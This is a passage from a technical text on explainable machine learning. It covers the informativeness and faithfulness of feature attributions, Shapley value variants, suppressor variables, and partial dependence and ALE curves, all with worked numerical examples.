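Even an exact explanation may leave the model's behaviour on other cases completely open. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* by asking which functions a reader can exclude. The reader knows that the model belongs to some class of functions, such as all decision trees. From the prediction at x, the reader can exclude every function in the class that has a different value at x. From the explanation, the reader can also exclude those that have a different explanation there. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of other cases, it rules out some pattern of predictions on the sample that was still possible given the prediction at x.

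An explanation that only repeats the model's prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative. For a linear function, the gradient is as informative as it could be, because the gradient and the prediction at one input together determine the whole function.

If a model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at x rules out no predictions for any finite set of other cases. Any such function with the right prediction at x can be bent inside a tiny region around x until its gradient there has the reported value, without changing its predictions for those other cases. Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't help, because the slope can still swing between its limits over an arbitrarily short distance. But a limit on how fast the gradient changes lets a reader draw conclusions about other cases. For example, if a reader knows that the age model's slope changes by at most 3,000 euros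 per decade for each decade of age between 50 and 60, the prediction and gradient at 50 are enough to conclude that the prediction at 55 lies between 8,875 and 9,625 euros (it is 9,313), and that every prediction between 50 and 60 is below 10,000.

How informative a counterfactual is depends on whether it is provably the nearest point of another class, which software rarely guarantees. With that guarantee, the reader knows that every point closer to the input has the original class, even if the function is known only to be differentiable. Practical methods search for a nearby point and stop without such a proof. The reader then learns the class at one point, which doesn't determine a differentiable function's class at any other point. A limit on the slope of the score lets the reader infer the class of points around the counterfactual, if the software also reports the score there. For example,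 if that score is 0.2 past the cut-off and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, every point less than 0.1 away has the same class as the counterfactual.

SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Its values at a record x depend on the average prediction and on the model's predictions for records that share at least one feature value with x. With continuous features, a randomly drawn record almost never shares a value exactly. A deep enough tree can therefore give each sampled record its own tiny leaf, with any prediction, while keeping the SHAP values at x the same. A limit on depth prevents this because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. Once fitting the sample takes all of them, none remain for adjusting the SHAP values.

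An anchor is a rule such as "over 60 and admitted by ambulance", reported with its precision, which is the share of cases satisfying the rule that the model puts in the same class as x, the case being explained. If the precision is 95% and the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, the 5% of exceptions could include any finite set of those cases. Anchors are informative if the tree's depth is limited or the precision is 100%.

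The result for anchors shows how strict this standard is. A randomly chosen patient who satisfies the rule has a 95% chance of getting the same class, which most people would call information. But Günther and colleagues count only what a reader can exclude with certainty, and leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future research. Under their definition, collecting more explanations doesn't help, since the negative results hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, when the rules don't overlap). An explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region, so they treat informativeness as necessary but far from sufficient. The theorems concern tabular data.

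### What the impossibility theorems assume

Users often consult an attribution to learn how the prediction would respond if one feature changed a little. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the predicted chance of approval. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study this question in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline set of cases. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

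The theorem also needs two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature can vary continuously within some distance of its value in x, and the baseline includes values of it beyond that distance.
- The class of possible models contains functions that behave in either of the two ways the user wants to tell apart near x, and that are piecewise linear with two pieces further away. Networks with ReLU activations satisfy this if they are large enough and the two behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

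Under these conditions, no test based only on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The test's lowest detection rate across models is no higher than its highest false-alarm rate.

Changing a model far from x can produce any attribution at x without changing the model's behaviour near x. The age model has only one feature, so completeness requires the SHAP value of age at 50 to equal the prediction at 50 minus the average prediction. If patients' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, both are 10,000 euros and the SHAP value is zero, even though the prediction falls by 1,500 euros per decade at that point. Raising the predictions for patients over 60 until the average is 12,000 euros changes the SHAP value to −2,000 euros but leaves the predictions between ages 45 and 55 unchanged.

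A worst-case theorem does not establish that ordinary trained networks behave like the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They compared attributions for 20 test cases with the network's response when one feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

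The theorem does not apply to gradients because they are not complete. A gradient correctly shows how the prediction responds to a small enough change. How small the change must be depends on how fast the slope can vary, which Günther and colleagues had to limit.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, complete and stable across retrained models. The paper includes a version of the proof checked by computer in the proof language Lean. If two equally good models rely on two correlated features in opposite orders, a single ranking of those features must be wrong about one of the models. An auditor of one deployed model can avoid the problem by giving up stability across models.

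### Limits, stated errors and extra queries

The theorems suggest restricting the model and telling the reader about the restriction. This helps more when the restriction is tighter. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, but one of depth 20 can have more than a million, so a reader who knows only that the depth is 20 can rule out very little in practice. Mehrpanah and colleagues took a step in this direction for image networks by rounding off the bends in the activation function. A restriction may lower accuracy, and the analyst can measure the drop on test data.

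Another reply is to report the error of the local fit. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if f̂ is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating how well the explanation fits f̂ near the case and showing the user that estimate. The estimate should come from perturbations that were not used to fit the explanation. Han and colleagues knew of no LIME implementation that held out perturbations for this test, so a fit could look better than it was.

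An explanation can fit the model well on average over a neighbourhood but badly close to the point being explained. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a network on an artificial problem with two features, chose 50 points where its predicted probability was close to 50%, and fitted a logistic model around each. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the point. Burger also compared each fit with a constant prediction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than the constant. The average score was 0.742 overall and 0.258 near the point.

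This problem is more extreme in the age model. Between ages 45 and 55, the line fitted to ages 20 to 80 has a typical error of 758 euros, while a flat line at 10,000 euros has a typical error of 411 euros. A reader interested in patients close to 50 would therefore be better off with no explanation than with the fitted line.

A low error also does not make the coefficients unique. In Burger's experiments on census data, changing how LIME sampled its perturbations altered the coefficients without a comparable change in fit on held-out points. A low error does not show that the perturbed records make sense either. When Burger added random noise to five numerical features, about 73% of the records were physically impossible, whether or not the noise preserved the correlations between features. Most people in the data have no capital gains or losses, so symmetric noise makes each of these two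 values negative about half the time.

Often the simplest check is to run the model again. KernelSHAP gives "sepsis" an attribution of 0.3 in the referral letter, and a doctor might infer that deleting the word would lower the prediction. Running the model without the word shows that the prediction stays at 0.9. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries can settle whether a model responds to a feature, if the model's slope has a known limit. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and the analyst wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05. Each random query then has at least a 40% chance of detecting such a change, so five queries detect it with a probability of at least 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the same task takes roughly 20,000 queries for ten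 features together.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its system uses attributions and similar methods to generate claims about a model, then tests the claims by editing the input and running the model. A test counts as inconclusive if the edit produces an impossible input. This seems a sensible use of attributions, but it requires access to the model, which people affected by its decisions rarely have.

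### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends using models that people can read, so that no separate explanation has to be fitted. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and Rudin argues that people then can't trust either the explanation or the model.

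An imitation can also use different features from the model it imitates. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model, found that the linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. In that case, race could have been given a nonzero coefficient because it compensated for non-linear effects that the linear model could not represent.

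Rudin's alternative for this task is a model with three if-then rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, which is as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability requires giving up accuracy, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in accuracy on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm would have. These examples are persuasive, but they don't show that a readable model will match a black box on a new problem, which an analyst can check by training both. For images, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy.

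The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations that imitate the whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly right. For example, anyone who can run the model can confirm that deleting "urgent" from the referral letter lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0.7. A readable model exposes arbitrary choices but does not remove them. In the example with two identical blood-test columns, a linear model with coefficients of 3 and −2 is completely transparent, but the data do not determine those coefficients. Even so, when a readable model is as accurate as a black box, the black box and its approximate explanation seem to add nothing except protection for the vendor's trade secret.

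### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is easy to check when the analyst already knows which features the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any product review, and LIME found more than 90% of those words. A method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the trees, where deleting a single word often doesn't change the prediction. But models this simple can mostly be understood without LIME, and success on them may not carry over to a large network.

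For other models, testers usually alter the input and record the change in output. Sufficiency is the fall in the prediction when only the highlighted words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better. The two can disagree even on the referral letter:

| Highlighted word | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| "sepsis" | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
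| "urgent" | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |

The better explanation is "sepsis" by sufficiency but "urgent" by comprehensiveness. Infidelity, a third measure, is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict how random changes to the input change the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

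Such reversals also occur in practice. *DeepFaith* (2025) compares explanation methods by ten measures on tasks that include classifying eye scans. On one of these tasks, plain gradients had a better (lower) infidelity than KernelSHAP, 0.004 against 0.038, but KernelSHAP had a better average rank over all ten measures, 4.2 against 13.2. The paper's own method had the best average rank, 3.4, but a worse infidelity than either. That method learns to explain by optimising such measures, so its high rank is weak evidence that it is more faithful in any other sense. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) advises testers to report several different measures and how they disagree.

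The way a test alters the input can strongly influence which explanation methods score best. When Han and colleagues set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion and the two methods that multiply by the input did best. When they added random noise, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. Like permutation, deletion tests the model on unfamiliar inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues add that scores depend on what replaces a deleted pixel and on the order of deletion. Retraining after each deletion avoids the unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a different model from the one being explained.

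Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, check five consistency relations between the behaviour of nearly equivalent models and their attributions, so they don't need a correct answer. A violation is a warning, but a method can satisfy all five relations and still be wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. This is close to what Günther and colleagues require of an explanation, except that the test measures average success and they require certainty.

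Shanklin and colleagues don't think any one measure is correct for every purpose. A tester has to decide what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. The setting can justify some of these decisions. For instance, US lenders must give rejected applicants a notice of the principal reasons, and one bank proposed selecting those reasons with a variant of Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues found that the purpose and form of the notice supported some of the choices in this procedure but left others open. If applicants will use the notice to decide what to change, a direct test is to make that change in their record and run the model again.

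## Reading feature importance when features are correlated

A reader can misunderstand a high score even when f̂ equals f* and the software computes every attribution exactly. When features are correlated, the best possible model may need a feature that has no relation to the outcome, and attribution methods differ in how much credit they give it.

### An explanation defined on the target function

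*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) begins with the Bayes classifier, which is the target function f* under 0-1 loss. Its explanation for a case x₀ is the gradient, at x₀, of the probability that the outcome differs from the class the Bayes classifier chose. A large positive entry means that cases with a slightly higher value of that feature belong to the chosen class less often. This explanation describes the distribution P and doesn't depend on a trained model.

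Nobody knows that probability, so Baehrens and colleagues used the trained classifier instead. If it returns only classes, they fit a second classifier that estimates probabilities from the classes the first one gives to nearby cases, and take the gradient of those probabilities. When they tried this on 150 iris flowers, the gradients indicated that *Iris setosa* differs from *Iris versicolor* in having smaller petals, and *Iris virginica* in having larger ones. Strictly, these results describe the second classifier, which imitates the trained one, rather than the flowers.

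If f̂ equals f* and returns probabilities, the model's gradient satisfies the original definition. Even then, the gradient may not show which features are informative about the outcome.

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Shapley values have the same problem, and they also require a choice that gradients do not. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

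φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, the formula for the second one reduces to

φ₂ = ½ [ v({2}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({1}) ]

The formula does not fix v. A model needs a value for every feature, so the analyst has to decide how to fill in the unknown ones. There are two common versions:

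- The marginal version draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, whatever the known values are: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. Some papers call it interventional.
- The conditional version draws them only from cases that share the known values: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. Some papers call it observational.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that separates the two. Let Y and X2 be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X1 = Y − X2. The perfect model is then f(x) = x1 + x2, which recovers Y without error. For instance, Y could be the true level of a blood marker relative to the average, X1 the level that a machine displays, and X2 the amount by which the machine reads too low that day. X2 contains no information about the patient, but adding it to the displayed level gives the true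 level.

For a patient with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the display shows an average level, the machine reads one unit too low, and the model correctly predicts 1.

| | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| v with nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| v with only X1 = 0 known | 0 | 0 |
| v with only X2 = 1 known | 1 | 0 |
| v with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of X1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score of X2 | 1 | 0.5 |

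The two versions give different expected predictions when only the offset is known. In the marginal version, the displayed level still averages 0, so the expected prediction is 0 + 1 = 1. In the conditional version, a machine that reads one unit too low displays −1 on average, so the expected prediction is −1 + 1 = 0.

Both versions give credit to X2, although it is unrelated to Y. The conditional version does so because, in the ordering where X1 comes first, learning the offset after the displayed level raises the expected prediction from 0 to 1. This version can credit X2 even when the offset is zero. For a patient at (1, 0), the displayed level alone gives an expected true level of 0.5, since part of a high reading is usually machine error. Learning that the offset is zero raises this to 1, and X2 receives a score of 0.25. The marginal version gives X2 a score of 0 for the same patient.

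### Suppressor variables

A feature like X2, which is unrelated to the outcome but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature, is a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give age as a possible example. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so if a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, a good model uses age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusually high.

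Suppressors can be as prominent in a model as informative features. In a classification example that Haufe and colleagues also use, the outcome Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. X1 is Y plus noise of variance 0.8, and X2 is pure noise of variance 0.5. The two noises have a correlation of 0.8. The best linear rule subtracts the part of the noise in X1 that X2 predicts, so the ratio of its weights is

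w2 / w1 = −0.8 × √(0.8 / 0.5) = −1.01

Scaled to unit length, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so a reader who ranks features by the size of their weights would put the suppressor, X2, first. X2 alone predicts no better than chance, but adding it to X1 raises the accuracy of the best rule from about 87% to about 97%.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for what several explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods return on this example. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance, partial dependence plots and both kinds of Shapley value all assign importance to X2. With the numbers above, permutation importance is about 1.9 for X1 and 0.5 for X2. The nearest counterfactual changes X2 slightly more than X1, because the shortest path to the decision boundary is parallel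 to the weight vector.

Some methods give the suppressor exactly zero:

- The Pattern method replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's score. For X2, the contribution through X1 is 0.70 × 0.506 and the direct one is −0.71 × 0.5, and they cancel.
- An M-plot shows the average score among cases that have a given value of the feature. For X2 it is flat, while the partial dependence plot has a slope of −0.71.
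- FIRM, the feature importance ranking measure, is the standard deviation of the M-plot's height over all cases.

All three describe how the score varies with one feature in real data, where the other features vary along with it. But Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that M-plots can mislead when two features interact.

Haufe and colleagues turn the difference into a formal criterion, the statistical association property. A method has this property if a non-zero score for a feature always indicates that the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. The Pattern method has it in these examples, but reading a linear model directly does not, even though such a model needs no post-hoc explanation. Readers can see that the blood-marker model is x1 + x2, but they cannot tell from the equation alone that X2 is unrelated to Y. If X1 and X2 were independent measurements of two symptoms,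 the model could have the same equation and both features would be informative.

### Truth to the model or truth to the data

Much of the dispute about Shapley values concerns which version of v is correct. The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined v by the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that v should be defined by the marginal version. They treat a program's inputs as causes of its output. Setting one input leaves the others unchanged, so the unknown inputs should keep their overall distribution. This argument requires no theory of how the features affect each other in the world, because it concerns only the program's inputs.

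Their main example is a model f(x1, x2) = x1 with two yes-or-no features that are always equal. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The marginal version gives all 0.5 to X1, while the conditional version gives 0.25 to each feature, even though the model ignores X2. In the earlier example of a blood-test count stored twice, the conditional version would also split the credit equally, whichever field the model uses.

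Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, in which the marginal scores were much closer to the correct contributions. This is weak evidence, because they defined a feature's correct contribution as its coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean. That product is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so the experiments could only measure how accurately the software computed it.

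Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also criticise the conditional version but do not settle on the marginal one. Supporters of Shapley values often cite a theorem that only Shapley values satisfy a certain set of desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the theorem applies once v is given, and that different choices of v lead to very different attributions. The conditional version violates one of the properties, Dummy, which requires that a feature the model never uses gets zero attribution. In their experiment, a linear model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven.

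The conditional version is also hard to estimate. If the analyst uses the training data as the distribution and no two patients share an exact value of any feature, any single feature identifies the patient. The first feature in each ordering then gets all the credit, so every feature gets the same score when averaged over all orderings. Counting nearly equal values as equal helps, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

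Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, which takes the missing values from one comparison case. They prove that it is the only method with a longer list of properties. The analyst has to choose the comparison case, and this choice can decide the result. Comparing the patient at (0, 1) with an average patient on a day when the machine was accurate, at (0, 0), gives scores of 0 for X1 and 1 for X2. Comparing the same patient with an average patient measured on the same day, at (−1, 1), gives scores of 1 and 0. The second comparison seems closer to what a doctor would want to know, and it gives the suppressor no credit, but choosing it requires knowing that X2 is a property of the machine.

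*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither the marginal nor the conditional version is right in general. It recommends the marginal version for being true to the model and the conditional version for being true to the data, and supports each recommendation with a case.

The argument for the marginal version uses an example from credit. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each version of the Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. The test strongly favours this version, because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal score. Still, an applicant who wants a different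 decision from this model needs to know which inputs would change it.

An example from biology supports the conditional version. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional version spreads credit over the whole group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. An elastic net, a linear regression whose penalty spreads weight over correlated features, did about as well with marginal scores. It took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

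Chen and colleagues also show that crediting features the model never received can be useful. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from four features, which did not include body mass index. The conditional version gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with the features in the model. An auditor could use this to detect that a model depends indirectly on a trait its developers left out, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis would also work.

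The advice to use marginal scores for questions about a particular model seems sound. The advice to use conditional scores for questions about the data needs a qualification, because those scores are true to the data only in a limited sense. In the blood-marker example, they give half the credit to a suppressor, a feature that is independent of the outcome. A biologist who ranked genes by conditional scores could still send a suppressor for laboratory testing.

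### Whether credit to a suppressor is an error

Haufe and colleagues reject both versions for most of the purposes people have in mind. They argue that checking models and data, discovering associations, and finding out what to change in the world all require the statistical association property.

The argument is convincing when importance scores are used for discovery. Unrelated features can also score high, so a high score does not show that a feature is related to the outcome. The argument also holds when the scores are used to advise on what to change. Typing a larger offset into the blood-marker record raises the prediction but has no effect on the patient.

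The argument is less convincing when explanations are used to check models. One reply is that a model that needs X2 uses it, so a faithful explanation should include it. Suppose a technician enters an offset of 1 when the true value is 0. The prediction is then wrong by one unit, and an engineer who had read that the offset has zero importance would have no reason to check that field. Haufe and colleagues mention developers who want to know which features a model uses so that they can remove the others. A score of zero for X2 could lead those developers to remove a feature the model needs.

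In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) respond that measuring influence on the model can be useful, for example in debugging, but is not enough. X1 and X2 are correlated, so they do not vary independently in normal use, and changing one alone reveals little about how the model normally behaves. In the blood-marker example, the prediction always equals Y, so it is statistically independent of the offset. This argument describes normal use well, but a data-entry error or a broken sensor does change one field alone.

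Both sides can agree that an auditor cannot tell from a high score why the model uses a feature, and that guessing can do harm. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in men and women but has a marker whose normal level differs by sex. A good model uses sex to correct the marker for this difference. An auditor who saw a high score for sex might suspect discrimination and have the feature removed.

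The blood-marker example shows what could happen, with X2 representing the difference in normal levels. Without X2, the best prediction is x1/2. The mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.5, and the predictions, which were independent of X2, now have a correlation of −0.71 with it. Patients with X2 = 1 get predictions that are 0.5 too low on average. Removing the feature has created the bias that the auditor wanted to prevent. A law may forbid using sex anyway, but the auditor should know how much error and bias complying would add.

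The statistical association property also has a limitation, which Wilming and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition considers one feature at a time, so it does not suit data in which the information lies in combinations of features. Suppose two independent features are each symmetric around zero, and the outcome is positive when they have the same sign and negative otherwise. Neither feature alone is related to the outcome, but together they determine it. A method with the property would have to assign zero importance to both.

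### Benchmarks and later methods

To measure how often explanation methods assign importance to suppressors, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The class of an image affected a patch in the upper left and another in the lower left. A distracting signal, unrelated to the class, affected the upper left and the upper right. A model could therefore use the upper right to remove the distracting signal from the upper left. The researchers trained linear classifiers and scored each explanation by how well it ranked the class-related pixels above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

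LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifiers were almost always right. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations did moderately well. The Pattern method, FIRM and two extensions of Pattern to neural networks came close to 1. Some methods, including permutation importance, assigned much more importance to the upper right corner than to the lower left, where the class signal was undisturbed.

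The Pattern method's success was expected, because the benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class, and the method estimates that association in linear data like these. The poor scores of LIME and permutation importance are more informative, because they show that suppressors can dominate an explanation with 64 features, not just two. Wilming and colleagues do not claim that the numbers apply elsewhere, and they recommend simulations with realistic data from each field.

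*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended the idea to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. The method starts from a local linear explanation, such as LIME's. It then computes each feature's covariance with the linear explanation's output across real training cases near the one being explained. Dividing this covariance by the variance of that output gives the feature's new score.

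Their illustration is a version of the same-sign problem. The class depends on whether two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign. The model's three features are s₁ + d, s₂ − d and the disturbance d. LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients give d substantial credit, while PatternLocal gives it almost none. PatternLocal credits the other two features, although neither is related to the class by itself. This seems right, but it departs from a strict reading of the statistical association property.

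The size of the neighbourhood matters here as it did for LIME. In a very small neighbourhood, features that are correlated overall become nearly uncorrelated, so the conversion corrects little. In the blood-marker example, suppose the training cases get bell-shaped weights whose width is τ standard deviations of X2. The PatternLocal score of X2 is then 1/(1 + τ²) times that of X1, which is a tenth for τ = 3 but a half for τ = 1. An analyst therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to show the correlation but narrow enough for a linear explanation to fit.

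On a benchmark of images that contain simple block shapes, PatternLocal beat all the other explanation methods on the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the background noise was correlated, it did no better than two edge-detection filters that ignore the model, and sometimes worse. The filters did well because the shapes have sharp edges. In the examples shown from brain scans with artificial lesions, the filters failed and PatternLocal matched the lesions better. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against the known correct answers on validation images, but an analyst with real scans has no correct answers to tune against. PatternLocal also needs enough training cases near the one it explains, and inputs that line up with each other, as standardised scans do.

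*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another choice of v that uses knowledge of how the features cause one another. In the blood-marker example, this choice would still give X2 a score of 0.5 for the patient at (0, 1), because the offset matters once the displayed level is fixed.

### Asking a narrower question

The disagreements mostly disappear once the analyst replaces "how important is this feature?" with something more specific. In the blood-marker example, three such questions have clear answers:

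| Question | Measure | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far does the prediction move if someone raises this field by one unit? | Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Is the feature by itself related to the outcome? | Covariance with Y | 1 | 0 |
| How much worse is the best model without it? | Rise in lowest mean squared error | 1 | 0.5 |

An engineer worried about faulty inputs needs the gradient, a scientist looking for signs of disease needs the covariance, and someone deciding whether to keep paying for a measurement needs the rise in error. An analyst who reports Shapley values should at least state which version the software computed and report each feature's own association with the outcome beside its score.

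A feature with a high score but no association with the target by itself may be a suppressor, or it may be half of an interaction, as in the same-sign example. The correlations between features help to distinguish the two, because a suppressor has to be related to the feature it corrects, whereas interacting features can be independent. When a feature both interacts and corrects, the analyst needs to know how the measurements were produced.

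## Estimating a fact about the world through the model, with error bars

The question "How much worse is the best model without this feature?" has one true answer, which depends on the distribution P and the loss but not on any trained model. An analyst has only a trained model and a finite dataset, so any answer they report is an estimate and needs an error bar. Freiesleben and colleagues give five steps for turning such a question into an estimate with an interval around it.

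### Five steps, from question to interval

In their example, a researcher named Laura wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills in the Portuguese school data. The linear model's coefficient of 0.77 has a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.91. That interval is valid only if the true relationship is a straight line with well-behaved noise. The neural network doesn't depend on that assumption, but it has no coefficient to put an interval around. The five steps replace the coefficient with a quantity computed from the whole model.

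1. State the question as a property of the distribution. Laura asks for the average mathematics grade among students with a given Portuguese grade, E[Y | X_p].
2. Show that the target function would answer it. Under squared error, f*(x) is the average mathematics grade of students with record x. Averaging f* over all students who share a Portuguese grade gives E[ f*(X) | X_p ] = E[Y | X_p]. This requires knowing how the other features vary among those students. A question about what tutoring would do to grades generally fails at this step, because f* contains only associations.
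3. Define the same computation on the learned function, E[ f̂(X) | X_p ]. This is the M-plot, also called the conditional partial dependence plot.
4. Estimate it from data. Few students share any one grade, so Laura adds six copies of the dataset in which she moves the Portuguese grade up or down by one, two or three points. She considers such shifts realistic, because students have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. At each grade, she averages the predictions for all the students and copies that have it.
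5. Quantify the uncertainty.

Laura's curve rises mainly between Portuguese grades of 8 and 17. The intervals are narrow in that range and wide outside it, where she has few students.

Two errors separate Laura's curve from the truth. The model error is the difference between the answers that f* and f̂ would give if she knew the distribution of the features exactly. The estimation error comes from computing the answer for f̂ on a finite sample. Extra student records reduce the estimation error, even without mathematics grades, but they don't change f̂ or its model error. In her case, most of the uncertainty came from the model.

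Laura could also have averaged the actual mathematics grades at each Portuguese grade, without a model. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when another method is more reliable. They see an advantage in using one when features are easy to collect but outcomes are expensive to collect or arrive years later.

### Why the computation has to be continuous

Step 3 works only if a model close to f* gives an answer close to the true one. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore require the computation to be continuous, with the distance between two models measured over the cases that occur in P. Laura's computation passes. The square of an average gap is never larger than the average squared gap, so

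E[ (E[ f̂(X) − f*(X) | X_p ])² ] ≤ E[ (f̂(X) − f*(X))² ]

The right-hand side is the excess risk. If the excess risk were 1 squared grade point, her curve would have a root mean squared error of at most one point, averaged over students. The guarantee is weaker for rare grades. If 2% of students had a Portuguese grade below 8, the curve could be wrong by as much as seven points for those students.

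A gradient fails the requirement, as the ripple example showed. An ordinary partial dependence plot can also fail if features depend on each other. In the example with two identical blood-test columns, every model a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ has zero excess risk, but the partial dependence plot for x₁ has slope a, while the M-plot has slope 1 for every a.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

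The partial dependence of a function f at the value u of one feature is

PD(u) = E[ f(u, X_rest) ]

where X_rest stands for the other features, drawn from their overall distribution. Software estimates it by averaging over n records, many of which are unrealistic if the features are strongly correlated.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid the most distant of these records. The analyst divides the feature's range into K intervals, usually with equal numbers of cases. For each case, the software computes how much the prediction changes when the feature moves from the lower to the upper edge of the case's own interval, with the other features unchanged. It averages these changes within each interval, adds up the averages from left to right, and shifts the curve so that its mean is zero. These small steps don't solve the problem of exact duplicates, where the ALE curve for x₁ also has slope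 a.

Even without any error, the methods can draw very different curves. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, use a test function that shows this well:

f*(x) = x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂

Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The exact curves for x₁, each shifted to have mean zero, are as follows.

| Method | Curve for x₁ | At x₁ = −2 | At x₁ = 2 |
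|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | x₁ | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| ALE | x₁ + 0.45x₁² − 0.45 | −0.65 | 3.35 |
| M-plot | x₁ + 1.305x₁² − 1.305 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

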